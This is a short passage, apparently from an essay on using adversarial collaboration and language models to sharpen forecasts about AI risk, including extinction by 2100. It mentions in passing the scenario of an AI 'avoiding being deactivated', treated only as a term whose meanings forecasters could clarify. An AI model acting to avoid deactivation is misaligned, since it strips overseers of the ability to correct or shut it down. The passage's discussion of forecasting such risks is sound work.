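Mellers and colleagues didn't compare this with an ordinary adversarial collaboration, so the AI may have contributed little to the result. The dispute was also one that an experiment could test, unlike a dispute about extinction by 2100. The preparation is easier to transfer to AI risk. Before Blake and Yael made their forecasts, a language model could have listed the possible meanings of "avoiding being deactivated", and the moderator could have asked each of them which one they meant.
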